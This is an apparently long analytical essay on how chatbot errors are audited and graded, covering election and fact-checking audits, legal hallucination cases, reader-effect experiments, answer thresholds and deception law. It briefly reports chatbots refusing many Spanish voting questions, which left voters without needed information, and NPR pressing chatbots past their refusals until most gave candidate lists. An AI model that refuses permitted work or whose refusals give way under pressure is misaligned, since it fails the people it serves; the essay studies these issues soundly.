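Auditors who ask each question only once can miss intermittent errors. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, therefore put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports the first phase's results for 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

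Repeating a question can reveal errors that a single test would miss. A chatbot that gets a question wrong on one day in ten will pass a single test 90% of the time. Asked daily for ten weeks, it will give about seven wrong answers. The broadcasters in the EBU's study also asked each question many times, but mostly in different languages and with different instructions about which sources to use, so their results can't separate a chatbot's inconsistency from the effect of the wording.

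Full Fact's staff graded the answers by hand on factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes giving balanced information on democratic questions and not amplifying misinformation. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the most sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented old figures or policies as current, and several presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it.

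Prescription charges illustrate this kind of error. Many adults in England pay a charge for each prescription, while prescriptions are free in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. If someone asks what a prescription costs in the UK and the reply gives only the English charge, the answer is adequate for a reader in Leeds but false for one in Glasgow. Adding "in England" would correct it.

So the same answer to the same question can be harmless for one reader and a crucial error for another. Most people in the UK live in England, so the answer would mislead a fairly small share of readers, but that share would include nearly everyone in the other three nations who believed it. A grader who lives in England may not notice the mistake.

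The choice of questions also affects the results. In a separate analysis in August, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims already circulating online. Multiple models replied with misinformation, sometimes even after Full Fact had published a correction. This doesn't contradict the benchmark's more reassuring result, since the August questions concerned claims that had already fooled people.

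### A deadline that is too late

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, auditors tested seven AI products on questions where a wrong answer could stop someone from voting. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good and its founder, Page Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, cover ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two forms of Google's AI search. The nonprofit commissioned the company Dewey Digital to collect answers about 63 close races, using the exact wording of common Google searches.

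In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics contained outdated or inaccurate information. The nonprofit found that 5.9% of the answers could mislead a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. As in the EBU's study, more than half of the inaccurate answers were harmless by this measure.

This line is easier to apply than "materially mislead", because it names particular things that could go wrong. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) gives the example of Claude listing registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A voter who relied on them could have registered too late. If the dates had been too early by the same number of days, most voters would have registered sooner, although someone who asked after the false deadline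 might have given up.

A measure that only counts how many days off a date is would give the two mistakes the same score. Most of the harm depends on whether the date is too early or too late, and a grader can see this only by considering what the voter will do with it.

The test also found misleading answers that contained no clear error. These made up 5.8% of the answers across all the questions, including those about candidates and their policies, while 5.1% had a clear factual error. A fact-checker who looked only for clear errors would have missed more than half of the 10.9% of answers that the nonprofit considered faulty.

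Error rates varied more between products than between questions, so a single rate for "AI chatbots" doesn't describe any of them well. On voting questions, Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If each of the seven products contributed the same number of answers, the other four must have averaged about 7%.

McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported the results for NPR, the American public radio network. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that part of the research had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared answers from this interface with answers from the website and found them similar. A published side-by-side comparison would help settle the dispute over whether the auditors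 tested the product that voters use.

The products also failed voters by leaving questions unanswered. For questions in Spanish about voting, 32% of attempts produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. As with FActScore, refusing more often can improve a product's results, but it leaves voters without information they need, such as the deadline.

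### Accurate reports of a fake poll

Many audits check whether a source supports an answer, but the source can also be wrong. In October 2026, the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been making up its survey results. According to *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026), several major poll aggregators had already used the firm's numbers by then, and the numbers had appeared in chatbots' answers about 15 races.

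A chatbot that copied these numbers correctly was faithful to its source but wrong, like a summary of the old textbook that lists nine planets. Human editors had accepted the numbers too, so it seems fair to judge the chatbot less harshly than one that invents a poll, but the reader ended up with the same false belief.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers need to know whether a statement of the law is correct and which case supports it, since a judge may look the case up. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) therefore graded legal research tools on each separately. They called an answer incorrect if it got the law or the facts wrong, and misgrounded if it cited a source that didn't support its claim. They counted either as a hallucination.

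A misgrounded answer can be correct. If a tool states the correct rule but cites a real case about something else, the lawyer learns the rule but gets a citation that will fail in court.

Legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, two large legal publishers, hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time on about 200 questions, even though they retrieved real legal documents before answering. The tests took place in 2024, so the rates are out of date, but grading correctness and grounding separately is still useful. Under that system, the correct answer "eight" would pass for correctness but fail for grounding if it cited a real report about rainfall that didn't support it.

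Courts have seen the same kinds of failure. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers suing an airline in New York filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined them $5,000. He objected less to their use of ChatGPT than to how they kept defending the decisions after the airline's lawyers and the court questioned whether they existed.

In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a claim against Qatar National Bank in which the claimant's side cited 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist. Many of the others were real cases that didn't contain the quotations credited to them or didn't support the argument. The claimant had done the research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

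Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of such decisions from around the world. It distinguishes invented cases, false quotations from real cases, and real cases that a party has misrepresented. The London claim had all three. They are harder to detect when more of the citation is real. A reader can search for a case to see whether it exists and search the judgment for a quotation, but recognising a misrepresented case takes legal knowledge.

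For that reason, the database probably contains too few misrepresented cases relative to invented ones. It also can't provide an error rate, because it covers only filings in which a court noticed a problem. Nobody knows how many other filings used AI, or how many of those had problems that went unnoticed. If the number of entries rises, lawyers may be making more mistakes, or judges may be getting better at finding them.

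### Why the rates are so far apart

Two sets of results from the same election year show how much an audit's findings depend on what it counts. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study by the company Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on news topics. The table combines the study's results for election questions with those of the test before the midterms.

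| What the rate counts | Rate | Audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Election answers that failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% | Forum AI |
| Election answers with at least one factual error | Nearly 36% | Forum AI |
| Voting-logistics answers with an outdated or inaccurate fact | 13.9% | Innovating for the Public Good |
| All answers with a clear error or a misleading claim | 10.9% | Innovating for the Public Good |
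| Voting-logistics answers that could mislead a voter | 5.9% | Innovating for the Public Good |
| All answers with a clear factual error | 5.1% | Innovating for the Public Good |

Studies of chatbots' answers to election questions have reported failure rates ranging from one in twenty to nine in ten. Part of the difference comes from what each study counted as a failure. An answer that cites a partisan website, for example, may fail for its choice of sources even if it contains no false claim. But even the rates for factual errors differ by a factor of seven. The studies tested different products in different months and asked different questions.

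Auditors choose questions for different reasons. The EBU took popular searches and kept those that the most broadcasters had published something about, without considering difficulty. The midterms test used Google's suggested searches. NPR, in its own test, pressed chatbots to recommend candidates, often by telling them that the user was in a hurry, and four out of five eventually gave lists. OpenAI objected that this wasn't representative of how most voters use ChatGPT. The objection is fair if the result is used to estimate how often voters get such lists, but the result is still evidence that the chatbots' refusals were easy to get around.

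An audit can differ from ordinary use even when it asks popular questions. The EBU's broadcasters began each question by asking the assistant to use their own sources where possible. Many of them normally block AI companies from their websites but lifted the blocks during the test. Ordinary users may therefore have received answers based on worse sources than the answers the journalists saw.

None of the published rates comes with a human baseline, a score for people doing the same task under the same rules. The EBU acknowledges that all news organisations make some errors of these kinds, and notes that they have procedures for correcting them. But if the same journalists had graded short answers by reporters, without knowing who wrote them, some of those answers would surely have had issues too. The assistants' 45% would be terrible next to a human rate of 5%, but much less so next to 30%.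 The study of clinical notes by Asgari and colleagues at least included notes that clinicians had written.

The choice of judges matters because they decide what could mislead a reader. The EBU's journalists know the news well and graded answers without being told which assistant had produced them. But they knew the answers came from AI, and their employers compete with these products for readers and want regulators to act. Each journalist graded about eleven answers on average, so a few strict or lenient graders could affect the result for one broadcaster.

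The checks on the journalists' work probably had the opposite effect. Project teams reviewed every significant issue to check that the journalist had evidence for it and had classified it correctly. This could remove unjustified complaints, but it wouldn't find serious errors that a journalist had missed or graded as minor. Some errors would have been easy to miss, since checking a single answer could take several hours.

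The published rates apply only to the products as they were when tested, so they also go out of date quickly. The EBU's journalists graded answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but OpenAI had already moved ChatGPT's free users to a version of GPT-5 by the time the report appeared in October 2025. After the midterms test, Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, and Anthropic had recently changed Claude's standing instructions for requests for voting advice.

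The EBU has said it wants to continue its research on a rolling basis, and Full Fact plans to publish further assessments over the next year. If auditors keep the same questions, they can measure change, but companies may learn the questions and improve those answers in particular. If auditors replace the questions, some of the measured change may come from the new ones being easier or harder. They could estimate both effects by keeping some old questions and adding some new ones each time, provided that graders also regrade a sample of old answers to check that their standard hasn't changed.

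## What wrong text does to its readers

The auditors had to predict which errors would mislead a reader. Researchers can test such predictions by showing people a text and asking what they believe or giving them a decision to make. If severity grades are good predictions, the errors that experts grade as worst should distort people's beliefs and decisions the most.

### True headlines and vaccination

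One of the largest tests used news stories, not generated text. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied stories about COVID-19 vaccines that Americans saw on Facebook in early 2021. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they showed thousands of people headlines from 130 stories in randomised experiments and measured how the headlines changed their intention to get vaccinated. They used the results to predict the effect of all 13,206 widely viewed links about the vaccines, then combined the predictions with Facebook's figures for how many users saw each link.

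False headlines did the most damage per view. CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that false claims, such as that the vaccines contained microchips, lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points. This is consistent with the position in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, that misinformation has a small average effect on intentions in experiments.

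In total, links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation reduced vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 points per Facebook user, while unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccines reduced them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. The main reason is that few people saw the flagged links, which had 8.7 million views, or one for every 27 of Facebook's 233 million American users. At 1.5 points per view, that comes to about 0.06 points per user, close to the published estimate.

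A *Chicago Tribune* headline had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. It began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", which was true. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a headline on social media never open the article. The headline misleads by implicature, because it suggests that the vaccine caused the death.

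The comparison only roughly separates false text from misleading text. Fact-checkers don't check everything, so some unflagged stories may have contained false claims. Others may have reported real risks accurately, and a reader who became more hesitant after such a story wasn't necessarily misled. The experiments measured whether people intended to get vaccinated, not whether they did or whether their beliefs were false. These problems make the factor of 46 uncertain, but a slightly misleading text with a huge audience can still do more damage than a blatant falsehood that hardly anyone sees.

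### Misled by a true answer

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) compared true but misleading answers with lies more directly. In the study, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth much more for commercial development than for housing, and the owner asked the buyer which one was planned. Every buyer planned commercial development. Some admitted it, some claimed to be planning housing, and some paltered, giving a true but misleading answer that began "We have only ever developed residential property before."

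| Buyer's answer | Owners who expected commercial development | Average lowest price accepted | Buyer's honesty, as rated once the owner knew the truth (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The palter worked almost as well as the lie. None of the differences between the two in the table was statistically significant, although a study with fewer than 30 people per group could easily miss a modest difference. The experiment also had no buyer who avoided the question. The owners already knew that the buyer's company built housing, so many might have expected housing even without an answer. We can't tell how much of the false belief came from the palter.

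Before the owners learned the truth, they trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally. Afterwards, their trust in palterers and liars fell by similar amounts. In an online version with 155 people, average trust on a scale from 1 to 7 was 3.5 for an honest buyer, 2.5 for a palterer and 2.2 for a liar. The difference between the last two was again not significant. Webber argues that we can still rely on what a misleading speaker states outright, but the participants don't seem to have trusted palterers much more than liars for that reason.

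People who paltered (misled someone with true statements) judged themselves less harshly than the other person did. When Rogers and colleagues had pairs negotiate by online chat, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers rated it at 2.8. In another experiment, people who imagined selling a faulty car thought worse of their own palter if the buyer had asked about the fault directly. A chatbot's misleading statement usually comes in reply to a direct question, so users who discover it may be as unforgiving as the sellers were.

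One of the co-authors, Francesca Gino, later faced allegations of falsifying data in other papers. The Many Co-Authors project records who collected the data for Gino's joint papers. In its *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors on the paltering paper say that she collected data only for a preliminary survey, not for any of the experiments, and the fourth doesn't know.

### Which errors people notice

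A reader who notices an error can discount it, so its effect depends partly on how easy it is to spot. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this with AI-generated reasoning. A model was given a picture with a short description and reasoned step by step about whether the scene was morally acceptable. The researchers left some of this reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Each of 800 people read one example, reported whether it contained an error, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and trusted the system.

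| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust | Missed the error and gave a high rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.2 | 3.2 | – |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.0 | 2.9 | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.5 | 2.3 | 14.5% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.4 | 2.2 | 13.0% |

People were much worse at noticing omissions. Even with the reasoning intact, 15.5% reported an error, and omitting a step raised that rate by only about 24 percentage points, compared with more than 50 for each of the other two errors. This is perhaps partly because some of the missing steps seemed too obvious to state, in which case readers weren't wrong to ignore them. AI models that checked the same reasoning were also worst at detecting omissions. With a more specific instruction, one model detected up to 90% of them but also reported errors in half of the intact examples.

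Readers who missed an error trusted the system about as much as those shown reasoning without errors, while readers who noticed one trusted it much less. People who already distrust AI may be quicker to report an error, which could explain some of this difference. Confident wording made people less likely to notice errors but had almost no effect on their trust. All readers had to say whether there was an error before rating the system, so casual readers would probably notice fewer errors.

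These results are about moral judgments with nothing at stake, but other studies also suggest that the least obvious errors are the most likely to mislead. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people became worse at recognising chatbots' errors as the answers became more fluent and plausible. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more answered questions more accurately when the chatbot was right and less accurately when it was wrong.

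### What errors do to trust

People seem to react to errors they know about, but not always strongly. Participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) described how encountering hallucinations had affected their trust, which was unchanged in 49% of cases, slightly lower in 20% and much lower in 31%. These self-reports don't show whether the errors that lowered trust the most were the most serious.

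*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured people's reliance on an AI diagram-drawing tool by their willingness to pay for it. Each of the 577 participants first saw ten attempts by the tool, of which one, three or five failed. The failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants could then pay to use the tool on further diagrams and earn 50 cents for each success.

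People offered an average of 27 cents after seeing one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, and who cared only about average winnings, would have offered 45, 35 and 25 cents. The participants may have expected more failures because they had to write the tool's instructions themselves, but their offers also fell by only 6 cents between one failure and five, compared with 20 cents for that person.

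Failures on simple diagrams reduced the offers by only 1 cent more than failures on complex ones, a gap that could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected a larger difference because failing at something easy is more surprising. A failure on a simple diagram may be more embarrassing, but it cost the participant the same 50 cents as a failure on a complex one, so the experiment doesn't test how people respond to errors with different consequences.

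*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) sorted users' comments on different kinds of chatbot error. About 18% of the comments on a hallucination expressed a loss of trust, compared with 9% for an ordinary factual error, but slightly fewer called the hallucination a major error (8% compared with 9%). A hallucination may make people doubt a system's other answers even when they don't consider the mistake itself serious.

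### When the readers are models

Chatbots often read documents before answering, so a misleading document can affect the answer before any person sees it. In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared true but misleading text with false text that points to the same wrong answer.

Their 959 multiple-choice questions include some about minimum wages in American states. Suppose the question asks for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, which was $9 an hour. The model could receive any of three texts:

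- Correct: it was $9 on 1 January 2015.
- True but out of scope: it was $10 on 1 January 2016.
- False: it was $10 on 1 January 2015.

The last two both suggest $10, but only the false one contradicts the correct text. Wang and colleagues tested six fairly small models on questions that each model could answer correctly without any text. The table gives the average share of these questions on which a model switched to the suggested wrong answer.

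| Text that the model received | Chose the suggested wrong answer |
| --- | --- |
| True but out of scope | 29.3% |
| False | 75.4% |
| True but out of scope, with the correct text | 0.9% |
| Correct text, then false text | 3.9% |
| False text, then correct text | 38.1% |

False text misled the models more than true text about the wrong time. Adding the correct text almost eliminated the errors caused by the true text, but more errors remained with the false text, especially when it came first. This makes sense because a wage of $9 in 2015 is compatible with a wage of $10 in 2016, while two different figures for 2015 conflict and the model has to choose between them. The remark about schoolchildren is also a true statement about the wrong time, so adding the current count should work in the same way.

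The average of 29.3% depends heavily on one model, OLMo-2-13B, which chose the suggested answer 72.8% of the time after reading the true text. Without it, the average is 20.6%. When asked separately whether a text applied, the models identified only 62.4% of the out-of-scope texts, although each one stated its date, place or subject. Even when a model had recognised the mismatch, it chose the suggested answer 20.3% of the time.

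Telling the models to use only applicable text, and otherwise to decline, lowered the rate of errors caused by true text to 15.1%. But it also lowered correct answers from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models declined most of the questions. The error rate alone would make this look like a clear improvement.

The palter in the land negotiation misled people almost as often as the lie, whereas true text misled these models much less often than false text. These results don't conflict, because the buyer chose a statement to hide the plan, while the out-of-scope texts openly gave the wrong year or place. The models also had to pick from five options without reasoning first, so larger models that reason before answering might do better.

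### Asking readers for their judgment

Müller and colleagues argue that whether an error does harm depends on how the reader interprets it. A reader may notice and ignore a false claim that is worded cautiously, but act on one that is worded confidently, even if both have the same error label. Their System Hallucination Scale therefore asks readers about five topics: accuracy, sources, logic, deceptive presentation and whether the system accepts correction.

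Readers rate two statements on each topic, one favourable and one unfavourable, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The score is (p − n) / 4, where p is the rating of the favourable statement and n is the rating of the unfavourable one. The score for presentation is 1 if a reader strongly agrees that false information was easy to recognise and strongly disagrees that the chatbot presented it confidently and misleadingly.

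The 193 participants completed 386 questionnaires, in 4.2 minutes on average. They answered related questions consistently, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87 (values above 0.8 usually count as good). Of the 47 students who ran the sessions, 87.2% thought participants understood the questions. Participants agreed in 43.8% of the questionnaires that the chatbot had presented false information confidently and misleadingly, but they agreed in only 22.8% that it had frequently produced false information.

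These figures show that the questionnaire is clear and consistent, but not that it detects errors. The participants had to include trick questions, which probably increased alpha by making the ratings vary more. Müller and colleagues propose comparing the scores with expert fact-checks of at least 200 conversations. They expect a correlation of at least 0.4 and say the scale should be renamed or restructured if the correlation is below 0.2.

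The argument for looking at readers is sound, but people who don't realise a text has misled them have no reason to rate it badly, so the text that deceives most successfully could get the best score.

### Where expert grades and reader effects differ

Experts' judgments partly match the effects on readers. Experts often treat a false claim as worse than a true but misleading one, and false text did more damage per view in the vaccine study and misled the models more often. In Asgari and colleagues' study, doctors graded hallucinations in clinical notes as major more often than omissions, and in Park and colleagues' study, readers lost more trust after an invented detail than after an omission. But this agreement is partly misleading, because readers lost trust after noticing the invention, which also made them less likely to rely on the answer.

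The doctors' grades don't account for how likely a reader is to catch an error. Suppose an omission does half as much harm as an invented detail when a reader misses it. If readers miss errors at the rates in the experiment on moral reasoning, 60.6% for omissions and 33.7% for invented details, the omission does about 90% as much harm on average. A doctor reading a clinical note would miss errors at different rates, but an error with a lower grade can do almost as much harm as one with a higher grade if readers miss it more often.

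Grades for individual errors also don't account for how many people see each error. If a chatbot invents a court case for one user and gives a million others an outdated voting deadline, we can use a severity scale to judge which error is worse for one reader, but not which does more harm overall. The palter experiments suggest that a scale that marks only false claims would also miss some harm. It would give the buyer's true but misleading answer no penalty, although owners who heard it accepted about $7 million less than those who heard the truth.

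None of these experiments used errors that experts had already graded, so nobody has directly tested how well the grades predict effects on readers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people use AI advice. All 18 looked at whether people relied on the advice, but only six looked at whether they checked it and two at whether they doubted it. None compared different topics, such as medical advice and film trivia, in the same experiment, so we don't know whether people are more careful when an error would matter more.

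The experiments also don't compare a minor error with a crucial one in otherwise identical answers, such as swapping Venus and Earth with answering "nine". Wanner and colleagues' altered answers would be a good starting point, since many already have a false key fact. Researchers could make versions with a false background fact instead, ask experts to grade both, and show each reader one version. They could then ask readers what they believed before and after, and give them a choice that depended on the answer. This would show whether the errors with the worst grades do the most damage.

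## Where a line between acceptable and wrong could be drawn

Anyone who has to approve a generated passage, or decide whether to release the system that wrote it, needs to judge whether the passage is acceptable as well as how wrong it is. There are four fairly simple rules for deciding this, though each misjudges some passages. The rules are to allow no false claims, set a maximum error score, fail any passage with a crucial error, or fail any passage that would mislead a reasonable reader about something material, meaning a point that could change what the reader believes or does about something that matters.

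| Rule | Passes but shouldn't | Fails but shouldn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No false claims | The remark about schoolchildren, as an answer to how many planets there are | Eight planets, with Venus and Earth swapped |
| Maximum error score | A long essay on the planets that is accurate except for giving their number as nine | A two-line answer with the right number and two trivial slips |
| No crucial errors | The right number, followed by the wrong diameter for every planet | "Nine. Sorry, that included Pluto, so it's eight" |
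| No reasonable reader misled about something material | Advice to swallow a small stone every day for the minerals, which a reasonable adult would ignore but a confused patient might follow | An accurate warning about a rare side effect, if most people overestimate the risk however clear the wording is |

Under a rule that allows no false claims, checkers don't have to agree about which claims matter. But long texts would almost never pass, because each additional claim raises the chance of at least one error.

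A maximum error score, such as the pass marks clients set for translations, works better for texts of different lengths and lets small errors add up to a failure. However, enough good sentences can make up for one disastrous one. Failing any passage that gets a vital claim wrong solves this, but someone has to know what the user needed, and a text full of minor errors can still pass.

The reasonable-reader test is closest to what most people want from a standard, and the EBU's journalists used a version of it. The test also covers true sentences that mislead, but it is the hardest rule to apply because the checker has to predict what readers will believe.

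### What a wrong answer costs

How strict any of these rules should be depends on what errors cost. Suppose a right answer is worth b to the user, a wrong answer costs c, and no answer is worth 0. If the probability of being right is p, the average value of answering is

pb − (1 − p)c

This is above 0 only if

p > c / (b + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, c = b and the threshold is b/(2b), or 0.5. If it does nine times as much harm, c = 9b and the threshold is 9b/(10b), or 0.9.

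Suppose a model answers a trivia question about the number of planets with nine, to which it assigns 80% probability, when the right number is eight. In a trivia game, a wrong answer might lose about as much as a right one gains. The probability threshold for answering would then be 0.5, so it was reasonable to answer even though the answer was wrong.

Suppose the user asked how many 500 mg paracetamol tablets an adult can take in a day. The usual limit is eight, and a light adult who takes nine a day for several days could damage their liver. If we set the harm of a wrong answer at 9b, the threshold is 0.9, and the model should have looked the number up or declined to answer. An error of the same size matters little to the trivia player. For a drug with a smaller margin of safety, a harm of 99b might be more realistic, which would raise the threshold to 0.99.

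The threshold applies to each answer, not to a system's average. Suppose a system answers 100 medical questions for which c = 9b, so the threshold is 90%. It has a 99% chance of being right on 90 of them and a 60% chance on the other ten. Its average accuracy is about 95%, which is above the threshold. The 90 safer answers have a total expected value of 81b, but the other ten have an expected loss of 30b, so the system would be more useful if it declined those ten.

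Declining isn't always worth 0, however. If it is worth d, the threshold becomes (c + d) / (b + c). Someone with the packet in front of them can easily read the leaflet, so d might be 0.5b, which raises the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95. Someone who will miss a deadline without an answer might lose 4b when the model declines. In that case d is −4b and the threshold falls to 0.5, so a system that declines whenever it has doubts isn't necessarily safe.

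### Telling the model the threshold

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding an instruction to each question that tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a mistake would lose t/(1 − t) points.

This is the cost rule with b = 1 and c = t/(1 − t), because

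c / (b + c) = [t/(1 − t)] / [1 + t/(1 − t)] = t

A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (For a target of 0.75, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

The proposal addresses how most benchmarks are scored. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, a model can only gain by guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for "I don't know". Some exams for people have long subtracted points for wrong answers, with the penalty stated in the instructions.

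Ideally the penalty would reflect the likely harm, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. A stated target at least makes the grading objective. It also lets one model do well at every target, whereas with hidden penalties no single level of caution does best on every test.

Models don't necessarily learn to follow such targets. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), the developers of an earlier training method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, found that it failed to produce different behaviour at different targets. The paper presents a new method, RLEC, that trains models to adjust when they answer or decline.

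The bigger limitation for judging severity is that, at a given target, every wrong answer loses the same number of points, whether it is "nine" or "nine billion". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and call the choice between correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy". For longer answers, their framework counts a response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, although they say it would be natural to consider the number of falsehoods.

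Suppose a model assigns a 99% probability to there being eight planets and a 70% probability to Venus coming before Earth. If the two are independent, the whole answer has only a 69% probability of being right. If the confidence target is 75%, the model should leave out the order and answer only "eight". That suits someone who only wants the number, but not someone who wants an overview and wouldn't mind a minor error.

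We could instead give each claim its own value when right and penalty when wrong. If the order gains 0.2b when right and loses 0.1b when wrong, its threshold is 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33, and the model should include it. This separates minor errors from crucial ones, but it requires someone to estimate the harm, which Kalai and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### How the law separates errors that matter

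Courts and regulators have long had to estimate harm, mostly without numbers. In American defamation law, a statement isn't false if it is substantially true. The Supreme Court applied this principle to invented quotations in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991). The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson had sued over a profile by Janet Malcolm that attributed to him several quotations he denied, including one in which he called himself an "intellectual gigolo".

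The Court held that minor inaccuracies don't matter if the gist of a statement is true. The test is whether the statement would affect the reader's mind differently from the truth. A newspaper report that a man stole $1,200 would be substantially true if he stole $1,000, but false if he had borrowed the money with permission. Even deliberately changing someone's words isn't a knowing falsehood unless it materially changes the meaning. The Court let Masson's case continue, but a jury found for Malcolm in 1994.

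This test compares the effects of two statements, not how inaccurate they are. Perplexity altered a quotation from the Unite union's general secretary, but the meaning barely changed, so the altered quotation might well pass.

American rules on deceptive business practices include a similar test. Under a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 1983, a practice is deceptive if three conditions hold:

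- There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer.
- The consumer is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The representation, omission or practice is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do about a product.

To show that a claim is misleading, the FTC only has to show that it would mislead a significant minority of reasonable consumers. It doesn't have to prove that a company intended to deceive or that anyone lost money. But a company isn't responsible for every misunderstanding. For example, an earlier FTC decision noted that a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but that this doesn't make the name deceptive.

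European Union law deals with omissions more explicitly. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a business misleads by omission if it leaves out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, and the omission is likely to lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Suppose a phone company's chatbot tells a customer that a contract costs €20 a month, but not that the price doubles after three months. The price it gives is correct at first, but the customer may sign a contract they would have refused if they had known about the increase. The directive also covers correct information that is presented in a deceptive way overall. It takes the limits of the medium into account, so a business may leave some details out of a short message but may have to provide them elsewhere.

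Under both sets of rules, if a practice targets a vulnerable group, such as children, authorities judge its effect on an ordinary member of that group. They would therefore judge the advice about swallowing stones by its effect on confused patients if the chatbot were made for them, but not if such a patient happened to use a general chatbot.

These rules apply to commerce, so they don't cover a free answer about planets. The idea is still useful elsewhere, because a checker who applies it must identify the reader and the decision that an error could change.

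### Generated text in court

Defamation law protects the subject of a false statement, even if the reader loses nothing by believing it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025), *Walters v. OpenAI* appears to have been the first lawsuit to allege that a chatbot had defamed someone. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real legal complaint involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a fictitious summary that accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement (Tedone, *AI one year on*, 2026).

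In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on what Tedone counts as three independent grounds. The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the summary as fact, that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he had no damages to recover. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) emphasises OpenAI's warnings about inaccurate output and Riehl's admission that he hadn't believed the accusation.

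The finding about the reader may not apply to other readers. A prospective employer who asked about Walters might have had no reason to doubt the same accusation. General warnings also do little to help, because they appear with true and false answers alike, so readers can't use them to decide which answers to doubt.

As a public figure, Walters also had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Goldman (2025) notes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the court refused to make a developer automatically liable for every hallucination, which seems right. But Goldman reads the ruling as implying that taking steps against hallucinations always rules out actual malice. If other courts accept that, a developer that reduces its error rate would be safe from public figures' claims over the remaining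 errors, however serious.

A German court took a much stricter view in 2026, in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with its search results. In January, a search for a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an overview that began with "Yes". It described the publisher as known for dubious business practices and linked it to companies it had no connection with. One source, a law firm's article, didn't mention the publisher at all.

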